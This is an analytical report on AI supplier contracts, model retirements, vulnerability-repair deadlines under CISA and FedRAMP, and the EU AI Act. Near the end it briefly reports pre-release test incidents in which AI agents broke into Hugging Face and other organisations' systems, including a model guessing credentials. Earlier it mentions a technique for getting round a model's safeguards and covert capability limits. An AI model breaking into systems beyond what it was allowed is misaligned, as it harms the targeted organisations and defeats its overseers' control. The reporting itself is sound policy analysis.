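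Contracts often omit service credits, which reduce the customer's bill after the supplier misses its target. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* describes companies that sign large AI contracts on standard terms with neither an uptime guarantee nor credits. Redress is paid to negotiate such contracts, so it has an interest in alarming buyers. In one of its cases, a four-hour outage disrupted client services at a financial firm that had no right to compensation. A month with a four-hour outage still has 99.4% uptime, which looks respectable. Credits would have returned part of the firm's AI bill but would not have covered its clients' losses.

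### Suspension and changes in behaviour

An uptime guarantee is also of little use if the supplier can suspend the service for reasons the guarantee doesn't cover. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that Anthropic's commercial terms let it interrupt access on security, legal or compliance grounds or because of a problem with one of its vendors, and that they leave the customer to bear the resulting losses. It also reports, in *Service Termination and Suspension Rights*, that Anthropic can close an account for any reason with 30 days' notice. These are a third party's summaries, and large customers may have negotiated better terms.

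Customers had to rely on these terms within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related, less restricted model, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall but had to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

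The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The outage lasted nineteen days, about 630 times the monthly downtime that a 99.9% uptime guarantee allows. No supplier could credibly guarantee uptime against such an order, but a contract can still specify what the customer receives during an outage. Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers whose software could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 lost some quality but still had a service. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait for Anthropic to restore access on those platforms.

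When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had also added a stricter safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that could help an attacker. The classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. When it flags a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A software team could therefore have found in July that a weaker model was answering some of the requests Fable 5 had answered in June, although the model name in its contract had not changed.

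Anthropic announced that change, but it had also placed covert limits on what Fable 5 could do. It withdrew those limits the same month, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Buyers can ask for notice of every change to the model, its safety filters or its default settings. A supplier will reasonably refuse to give advance notice of some security fixes, since attackers would read it too, but it could still tell customers on the day it makes them.

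Some obligations lie outside the main contract. Anthropic's terms for schools also require them to follow its usage policy, its list of supported regions and its service-specific terms. A school's lawyer should therefore check whether later versions of these documents apply automatically.

### Notice before a model disappears

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. Specialised variants get at least three months, and preview models may get only about two weeks. OpenAI may shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

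OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It announced on 14 October that it would shut those two models down on 14 January 2027, and its list gives no reason for the shorter period. The six-month minimum already appeared in an August copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations*. By the end of October, a customer had complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown lacked the required notice. A company can change a policy on its website more easily than a signed contract, so a customer that needs six months' notice should have it written into its own agreement.

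OpenAI removes models from its chatbot, ChatGPT, sooner than from its API. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave them in the API for the time being. It let some business and education customers use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April. GPT-5.1, whose API version dates from 13 November 2025, left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026 but stays in the API until April 2027. A teacher who builds a course around a particular model in ChatGPT may therefore lose it before the end of term, while a programmer who uses the same model through the API can keep it for more than a year.

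A supplier can also stop serving a customer without retiring the model. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. It used a change-of-ownership clause in the contract, according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). OpenAI argued that it could not trust companies run by Elon Musk to respect its terms. It gave the longest notice the contract permitted, 76 days, but withheld future models immediately.

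The programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had no part in this dispute. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching between cloud providers would not have helped them much when a supplier withdrew, because the rules protect customers who choose to leave. The cut-off did not happen, because OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Clubic. By then, Cursor had become Grok Build, and *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement also gave it newer models. Anyone who had spent the autumn moving to another supplier had taken an unnecessary precaution, though nobody could have known that in September.

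| Change | Notice |
|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 | None |
| Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 15 days |
| End of OpenAI's supply to Cursor (later reversed) | 76 days |
| Shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API | 92 days |
| Shutdown of GPT-5 in the API | 183 days |

Whether these periods are long enough depends on how quickly the customer can respond. An institution that needed seven months to respond, as the US government did for its three-day repair deadline, would miss every deadline in the table, including the one for GPT-5.

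### Rolling plans and reserves

An institution can update its plan every quarter so that it always looks a year ahead. If Anthropic had restarted its plan from actual demand each quarter, it could still have assumed tenfold annual growth. With demand growing at the 80x annual rate, demand would have been 1.7 times the plan at the end of each quarter, instead of eight times the plan after a year. However, a new plan helps only if somebody can act on it before the next one. A manager can add software licences or temporary staff within a quarter, but a data centre or a permanent post usually takes longer.

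Rolling plans also take up managers' time, because every department can argue for more money in each of the year's four rounds of negotiation. Staff may also put off long projects if they fear losing the funds in three months.

A reserve that nobody has assigned to a department can cover the period before new capacity arrives. If growth is steady, the necessary reserve, as a share of planned capacity, is

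reserve = (actual growth / planned growth)^t − 1,

where both growth figures are yearly multiples and t is the response time in years. Take an office that plans for 20% more work, but whose work doubles. If it needs six months to respond, its reserve should be (2/1.2)^0.5 − 1, or 29%. With a response time of three months, 14% is enough. Responding faster thus saves almost as much as it would cost to hold the other half of the reserve.

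If the work grew eightfold and the office still needed six months, it would need a reserve of 158%, which no finance department would approve. Reserves therefore suit moderate errors. They also have to be in a usable form. Cash would not have got Anthropic chips in April if no data centre had any to rent, and an institution can't hire trained staff in a week. Anyone looking for savings will be tempted to cut an idle reserve, so the institution should agree in advance who may spend it and on what.

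### Shorter terms, acceptance tests and second suppliers

Shorter contracts let a customer benefit when prices fall. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, 20% less than for Fable 5.1. A customer that had fixed the old price for a year would still have to pay it. But a short contract also gives the supplier an early chance to raise the price or refuse to renew. In a shortage, customers without reserved capacity are likely to wait longest.

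A model's retirement can change the price even mid-contract. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) compares the old models with their replacements. An office that sorts documents with GPT-5 mini might use a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month.

| Model | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $450 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends | $1,500 |
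| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper alternative | $150 |

The office's bill could more than triple or fall by two-thirds, depending on whether Luna is good enough for its documents. The office can find out with an acceptance test, a fixed set of tasks that a new version must pass before staff rely on it. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare answers, speed and cost.

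An office could build the test from 200 real documents that staff have already sorted, and agree on a pass mark before anyone sees the new results. The test should include harmless requests that a safety filter might block, since these caused trouble with Fable 5. A test of this size will catch a serious failure but not a small decline, because at 95% accuracy, chance alone can move the score by about three percentage points in either direction.

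The test also has to cover the office's own software. TecAdmin notes that OpenAI does not redirect requests to a retired model, so they produce an error. Some settings that worked with GPT-5 don't exist in its successors. An office that tested only the quality of answers in a chat window would miss these problems and might discover them on the day of the shutdown.

The main burden is repeating the tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks apart, according to endoflife.date. If each test takes one employee a week, testing every release in this one model line at that pace takes a seventh of a full-time post. An office can skip versions, but the supplier may change its advice in the meantime. In mid-November, OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By 1 December, ten days before the shutdown, it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol.

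Running the same test every month, even when nobody has announced a change, can reveal a new filter or a hidden limit. It makes sense to store the test cases outside the supplier's system, because a supplier can shut down its testing tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its tools for testing models, and advised customers to move to another product.

A second supplier protects against a dispute like the one over Cursor, but it requires another contract, security review and set of acceptance tests. Instructions that work well with one model may also need rewriting for another. The two suppliers may also fail together. If one has a long outage, its customers will turn to other suppliers, which may then have to introduce limits of their own. A government order could also cover several companies. Anthropic argued that applying the standard used for Fable 5 to the whole industry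 would stop nearly all new releases.

A tested fallback to an older model from the same supplier may be enough for an office that can work by hand for a week. A hospital that uses AI to sort urgent referrals has a stronger case for paying for two suppliers. It should send some real work to the second one every week so that staff know it still works.

### The case for annual budgets

An annual budget is still useful because it gives a legislature or a board a figure to hold managers to. If managers can revise the plan every quarter, they can also use the revisions to hide their failures, for example by building a spring overspend into the summer baseline. The board can reduce this risk by keeping the original plan on record and asking managers to explain each departure from it.

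Staffing is an even stronger reason for stability. People do not move house or leave a secure job for a post with three months of funding, and a new employee may need most of a year to become fully productive. A university that cut lecturers after one quiet quarter could not count on getting them back when students returned. Frequent changes would also drive away the staff who can most easily find work elsewhere, who are often the people an institution needs most when conditions change.

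The institution can therefore set permanent posts and its main priorities in the annual budget, and review AI subscriptions, computing capacity and temporary help every quarter. It can also move people between teams without hiring more. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by transferring people from other teams, which then had fewer staff.

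## Deadlines for repairing software flaws

Many service-level agreements (SLAs) set deadlines for repairing software flaws. Public records make it easier to see when these deadlines fail than when an annual budget does. A flaw remains dangerous until people complete five steps.

| Step | Who does it | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Researchers, the software's makers or an AI model | Searching the code |
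| Verify it | A security specialist | Reproducing the problem and ruling out false alarms |
| Report it | The finder | Writing a report that the makers can act on |
| Patch it | The makers | Designing and testing a fix |
| Install the patch | Every organisation that uses the software | Locating affected machines, testing the patch and restarting systems |

The makers of open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, are often volunteers known as maintainers. Faster searching helps users only if the people responsible for the other four steps can keep up.

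### Disclosure deadlines and repair SLAs

In most of the software industry, whoever finds a flaw by convention publishes its details 90 days after reporting it to the software's makers, or about 45 days after the patch if the makers finish one sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The delay gives the makers time to write a fix and users time to install it. The prospect of publication discourages the makers from ignoring the report.

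A repair service-level agreement (SLA) usually sets the deadline for installing a fix. A company might allow its staff 15 days for a flaw rated critical, 30 days for one rated high and 90 days for the rest, counted from when a scanner finds the flaw on one of the company's machines.

These deadlines limit how long a project has to fix each flaw, but not how many flaws can be reported at once. Suppose a small project can work on one serious flaw at a time and needs two weeks for each. It can patch six in 90 days, so if ten reports arrive on the same day, four will miss the deadline.

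An overloaded team can still report good figures. If 100 flaws fall due in a month and staff repair 60 on time and leave 40 open, compliance is 100% when only closed cases are counted, but 60% when everything that fell due is counted. ComplianceHub (2026) gives a similar example for scanning, in which a scanner covers all 4,000 machines on an organisation's list but leaves 1,200 of the network's 5,200 live addresses unchecked.

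### More reports than maintainers could handle

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Several of these partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results by 22 May:

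| Flaws in open-source code | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked candidates that proved valid | 1,587 |
| Checked candidates that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 |

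People had checked 28% of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and maintainers had patched 14% of the serious ones they knew about. The rows are not strictly successive stages, because some maintainers asked to receive findings before anyone had checked them. The 530 reports include 175 of these unchecked findings, whose severity only the model had rated.

Verification was the first step to reach capacity. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduced each problem, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report. They did this because maintainers were already receiving many poor reports written with AI. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

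Reporting the flaws faster would have moved the backlog to the maintainers. Several told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down to give them time to design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but this figure probably covers only finished patches. The 455 unpatched flaws could raise it considerably.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of patches. The project was only about six weeks old, so most of the 90-day periods were far from over, and some software makers patch flaws without announcing it. The first reason would no longer apply by late August, when the 90 days would have passed for every flaw reported by 22 May.

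### Doubts about the figures

The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that maintainers had patched so few flaws and criticised Anthropic for asking readers to trust data it would not release. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic withholds the data because details of an unpatched flaw would endanger users. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of individual flaws, but outsiders still need reliable totals.

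Nearly five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found that Anthropic's totals did not match (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its public ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Its separate list of flaws with official identifiers had 70 entries, while the main ledger contained 82 such flaws. Garrity also notes that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, which may explain some of the differences. VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which flaws matter, so it has an interest in casting doubt on a competitor's list.

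By then the model had found 26,153 candidates, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. At that average pace, the remaining 23,417 would take about three and a half years to reach it, even if the model found no more.

Garrity was also sceptical of Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings were valid, because the ledger contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because withdrawn findings make up about 9% of the ledger, close to the 8.6% implied by Anthropic's figure, and rejecting a false alarm is presumably quicker than patching a real flaw. But maintainers had not yet confirmed a fix for 2,096 reported findings, so the share of withdrawals could still rise.

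His evidence on severity is more troubling. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. A company that set its repair deadlines by Claude's ratings would have 78% more urgent cases than one that used the maintainers' ratings. Exaggerated severity ratings can therefore overload a team even if every flaw is real.

False alarms take up maintainers' time, as happened with curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Garrity's account of a blog post by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, the project received five findings from Mythos. Stenberg's team had to investigate all five, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a security flaw. If nine in ten findings were valid in every project, a project with five findings would get three or more false alarms less than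 1% of the time. Among more than 1,000 projects, a few would still be that unlucky, and their maintainers might be more likely to write about it.

Reporting flaws more slowly, as maintainers have requested, creates another risk, because an attacker could find a flaw while the finder holds back the report. Garrity found 18 flaws that makers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had probably found the same problems. The risk of delay grows as capable models spread.

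### Where the delay lies

Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, they used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies owning the code. A company can find, check and fix a flaw itself, whereas someone who finds a flaw in open-source code has to hand it over to volunteers.

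Anthropic does not give the severity of these flaws or the number of companies involved, so the figures do not show how much faster a typical company was. Firefox is a useful comparison because it is open-source but has paid maintainers at Mozilla. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the browser while testing Mythos, so open code was not in itself an obstacle to repairing them. The delay seems to come mainly from handing the work to people who have little time for it, and less from writing the patch.

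The US government's flaw database may have a similar problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database and has traditionally added its own analysis and a severity rating to each entry. According to CISA's 2021 rules, *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the database then held more than 160,000 flaws, and people had reported 10,342 flaws rated critical or high in one year, about 28 a day.

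A social-media post on home.social's *#cisa* page reports that NIST no longer rates every software flaw and now concentrates on a much narrower set. This is thin evidence, but if the post is right, a repair SLA that depends on NIST's ratings might set no deadline for an unrated flaw. The company's compliance figures would not show the omission.

When software makers do keep up, the IT departments that use their software have more patches to test and install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects the number of its patches to keep growing for some time.

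### How the federal deadlines changed

Since 2015, the US government has set deadlines for this last step through binding operational directives. Federal civilian agencies must follow these directives, which do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems that the military and intelligence agencies operate.

| Directive | Flaws covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 (2015) | Critical flaws on internet-facing systems | 30 days |
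| BOD 19-02 (2019) | Critical and high flaws on internet-facing systems | 15 days for critical, 30 for high |
| BOD 22-01 (2021) | Flaws that attackers were known to have used | Two weeks, or six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021 |
| BOD 26-04 (2026) | All flaws, sorted by four factors | 3, 14 or 60 days, or until the next system upgrade |

US government agencies were missing deadlines for repairing software flaws before AI became a factor. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that they did not always meet the 30-day deadline set in 2015. The government nevertheless halved the time allowed for critical flaws in 2019, according to iTnews' *Tightened vulnerability remediation deadlines for US govt agencies*.

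In 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* changed which flaws the agency treated as urgent by creating a catalogue of known exploited flaws. CISA had found that attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, and that some of the flaws they used were rated only medium or low in severity. CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue if the flaw has an official identifier, reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy. It aims to do so within 24 hours of learning of the attack.

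CISA granted no waivers from these deadlines. An agency that could not update a machine in time had to remove it from the network. But agencies that missed a deadline faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. They had to report the status of their repairs, so CISA could see the backlog.

Recent results outside government were worse. Verizon's annual report on data breaches found that organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full repair rose to 43 days, three times the standard deadline for agencies. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA officials quoted these figures when they announced the new directive.

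The figures cover organisations generally, most of which never had to meet CISA's deadlines, so they do not measure how federal agencies performed. The percentage could also have fallen without people doing less work. If the number of flaws needing repair had grown by 46%, a team already working at capacity that repaired as many as before would have gone from repairing 38% of them to 26%.

### What earns a three-day deadline

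CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which replaced the directives of 2019 and 2021 on 10 June, sets each deadline by four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue of known exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker automate every step of using it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw with an official identifier. Each agency must answer the first question itself, because the answer depends on where the machine is. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the directive's 16 combinations, which the following table condenses. "Check" means that the agency must also investigate whether an attacker has already broken in.

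| Control gained; can it be automated? | Exposed, in catalogue | Exposed, not in catalogue | Not exposed, in catalogue | Not exposed, not in catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total; yes | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check | 60 days |
| Total; no | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| Partial; yes | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Partial; no | 14 days | 60 days | 14 days | Next upgrade |

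A flaw with any three of the four risk factors must be repaired within three days, as Federal News Network correctly reported. For lower-risk flaws, the deadline depends more on which factors apply than on how many. If no other factor applies, a catalogued flaw must be repaired within 14 days, but a flaw that gives an attacker total control can wait for the next upgrade.

Published explanations of the rule disagree. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) states that every catalogued flaw that gives total control must be repaired in three days, but the directive allows 14 days if the machine is not exposed and attackers cannot automate the attack. Automox, which sells patching software, warns against simply counting factors, but says that a catalogued, automatable flaw with total control gets a slower deadline on a machine that is not exposed. The directive still requires that flaw to be repaired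 in three days. An organisation that copies the rule into its own SLA should therefore use the table rather than a summary.

A flaw's deadline can also change. If the flaw is not in the catalogue, taking the machine off the public internet always gives the agency more time. For catalogued flaws, it does so in only two of the four combinations. CISA can also cut the deadline for a flaw on an internal server from 60 days to three by adding the flaw to its catalogue, so an agency cannot plan its urgent work from its current list of urgent flaws alone.

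### One flaw under the old and new rules

CVE-2026-8452 is a flaw in NetScaler, a product that many organisations use to give staff remote access to their networks. ComplianceHub describes it as exposed, automatable and able to give an attacker total control. CISA added it to the catalogue in August 2026 with a three-day deadline.

| Situation | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, not yet in the catalogue | 15 days if rated critical, 30 if rated high | 3 days |
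| Exposed, in the catalogue | Two weeks | 3 days + check |
| Off the internet, in the catalogue | Two weeks | 3 days + check |
| Off the internet, not in the catalogue | No deadline under the two old directives | 60 days |

The old and new rules differ most before anyone has recorded an attack. Under the old rules, an agency had at least 15 days to repair an exposed NetScaler machine. The new rules allow three days, because the flaw already meets three of the four conditions. The new rules also set a deadline for machines that the old ones didn't cover.

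Suppose CISA adds such a flaw to the catalogue on a Friday. Under the old rules, an agency had ten working days to repair it. The new deadline is set in calendar days, so it falls on Monday, and the agency has to find people who can work over the weekend.

Agencies also have more to do than install a patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the steps CISA recommends. An agency should determine within two hours whether the flaw needs the full response. It should then preserve evidence that would disappear when a machine restarts, and install the patch within the first day. Staff spend the second day looking for signs of a break-in and the third writing a report. An agency that follows these recommendations has closer to one day than three for the repair itself.

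Deadlines can shorten even more for older flaws. In the same month, CISA gave agencies three days to repair CVE-2019-1068, a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Because its identifier dates from 2019, the default deadline under the 2021 directive would have been six months.

### Whether agencies can meet three days

CISA expects agencies to find most of the time for urgent repairs by postponing less urgent ones. When it applied the new rules to the flaws at one large agency, 1% needed repair within three days and about 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, hoped the directive would create no additional work overall. He told reporters that CISA had discussed the shorter deadlines with some agencies beforehand and rejected a 24-hour deadline in favour of one it thought they could meet.

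This is encouraging evidence, but it comes from a single agency that CISA did not name. The percentages also do not show how much work is involved. An agency with 200,000 open flaws would have 2,000 to repair within three days. And a count on one day does not show how many urgent flaws will arrive in a week when several makers release patches at once.

Tod Beardsley, who used to head the CISA section responsible for the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today, although he welcomes a clear rule. CISA had sometimes set deadlines of a day or a week before, and people outside the agency could only guess why. Tenable advises agencies to treat the check for break-ins as routine work, because most known exploited flaws give an attacker total control. Tenable sells tools for this work, but its argument fits the table,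 under which agencies must check for break-ins if a catalogued flaw gives total control and meets just one more condition.

These views do not directly contradict CISA's test, because the 1% figure describes all the flaws at one agency, while Beardsley was thinking about deadlines across the whole government. Even if only a small percentage of an agency's flaws are urgent, it could still face a new three-day deadline every week.

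Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), which reproduces an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws without a patch. An agency can sometimes disconnect the affected machine, but a hospital system or a benefits office may need to keep it running.

Even an agency that meets every deadline will be too late for some attacks. CISA's 2021 figures showed that attackers used 42% of known exploited flaws on the day they became public and half within two days. Attackers first used only a quarter between the third day and the 28th, when cutting the deadline from two weeks to three days could put a patch ahead of the first attack. The shorter deadline can also protect agencies that the first attackers did not target, which may be its larger benefit. According to Help Net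 Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026), CISA also acknowledges that patching is of limited use against attackers already inside a network, who more often rely on stolen passwords and poor settings than on unpatched software. The directive therefore concentrates on the edge of the network.

Federal agencies must meet the new deadlines in full from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting short deadlines for individual flaws. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October that CISA had ordered agencies to repair flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites, by that Thursday. It was still unclear how widespread the successful attacks were.

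CISA plans to reassess the deadlines every year and shorten them if attackers' AI improves, according to Automox. The directive accounts for changes in an individual flaw within days, but the deadlines in the table will stay the same for up to a year. In that time, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete could grow several times over.

### How FedRAMP moved its deadline forward

Agencies also keep data with cloud companies, which must repair their own systems. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, had planned to make new repair rules compulsory on 1 June 2027 and allow a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued its directive, FedRAMP (2026) brought the start date forward to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027.

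FedRAMP could react so quickly because it had already done most of the work. It had published a first version of the rules in August 2025 and run an open trial from February to May 2026, so officials mainly had to change the dates and finish the text. If they had started drafting in June, the usual consultation could easily have lasted beyond December.

Most certified cloud companies still scanned their systems once a month, which FedRAMP now considers insufficient. A flaw that appears the day after a scan can go undetected for four weeks, and one that appears at a random time goes undetected for about two weeks on average. A company on this schedule could repair every flaw within three days of finding it and still leave its customers exposed for most of the month.

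The new rules will put more flaws into the urgent group than CISA's do, because cloud companies must assume that attackers can automate the use of a flaw unless they have evidence to the contrary. But the new rules are also more flexible, because companies can sometimes reduce the danger without a full repair, for example by making the flaw unreachable from the internet.

During the grace period, a company that is not ready can keep its certification if it follows a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will tell every agency about it. After 7 March, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. An agency that depends on the service would then have to move its data elsewhere while trying to meet its own three-day deadlines.

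## Laws, standards and audits

In June 2026, FedRAMP brought its repair rules forward by six months. Three weeks later, the European Parliament and the EU's member states amended the AI Act of 2024, the EU's main AI law, to postpone a large part of it by up to sixteen months. The amendment is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), generally known as the Digital Omnibus.

The first draft of the EU AI Act described a kind of AI that was about to change, and the Act's duties were due to take effect before the standards explaining how to meet them were ready. Illinois has passed a law that requires frontier developers to have an outside audit only once a year, though models change every few weeks.

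### From the 2021 draft to the 2026 amendments

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them for. It banned a few uses. Software that ranks job applicants or marks exams counted as high-risk, so its makers would have to test it, document it and let people oversee it. A chatbot would mainly have to tell users that it was a machine. This approach comes from product safety law, where the manufacturer of a product such as a lift or a toy knows what it will be used for.

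The makers of a general-purpose model can't name a single use for it, because one model can write a poem, rank applicants and search software for flaws. EU member states were already discussing such models when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Parliament added duties for the models' developers in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the final version of the AI Act that December.

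| Date | Event | Years after the draft |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes the draft | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 1.6 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act, including rules for general-purpose models | 2.6 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
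| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products begin | 7.3 |

The duties that took up most of the 2021 draft will therefore start last, while the late additions already apply.

The Omnibus also added to the list of banned uses when the list was less than two years old. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union justified the change by citing "technological and societal developments" since it adopted the Act, including the widespread use of such tools.

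The new ban may stay up to date longer than the old list. It covers tools built for the purpose and general image generators that lack adequate safeguards against misuse their makers could foresee. Under the recitals, which explain how to read the law, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Developers will therefore have to improve their safeguards as methods improve, even if the law doesn't change. However, companies can't look up in advance exactly which safeguards will be enough.

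### The 10^25 threshold

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

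Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to process the text and four to calculate the adjustments. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold.

Once the model is in use, only the first two operations remain, so each token it writes takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. An answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16, a hundred times as many. None of these operations count towards the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that using more computing at this stage has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

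The gap is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. The Act's recitals count all the computing that developers use to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so reinforcement learning counts too. Only the computing that customers pay for after release is excluded.

As training gets cheaper, more companies will also cross a fixed threshold, and regulators will have to supervise them even though their models are no longer exceptional. US state laws set higher thresholds. Most of the duties in the Illinois law apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would meet the EU threshold but not the Illinois one.

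There is still a good argument for counting operations, because a developer knows the figure before release and can't easily dispute it, while a test score depends on who wrote the test and whether the model recognised it as a test. The threshold also creates only a presumption, so a company can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the number without a new law, but it first has to notice that a smaller model has become dangerous.

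### Incidents before release

Product law generally assumes that danger begins when a company puts something on the market, and the AI Act exempts much research, testing and development before that point. But some of the most serious incidents in 2026 happened during tests, including when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and when Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model guessed credentials and entered the systems of three companies.

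Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, argue that the law does not cover the testing phase and leaves Europeans "unprotected". The Commission rejects this, and its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says it can act against a provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, records both positions. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers agree with the critics and say the research exemption places testing outside the law.

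The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit points out that developers must have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. This requirement covers models that go on sale after testing, but it helps less with a model that a company uses internally for months or never releases, which may be its most capable one.

Illinois's later law partly addresses this. It requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The summaries give officials a reason to ask about tests before an agent escapes one, though they will not prevent an escape.

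### Duties before standards

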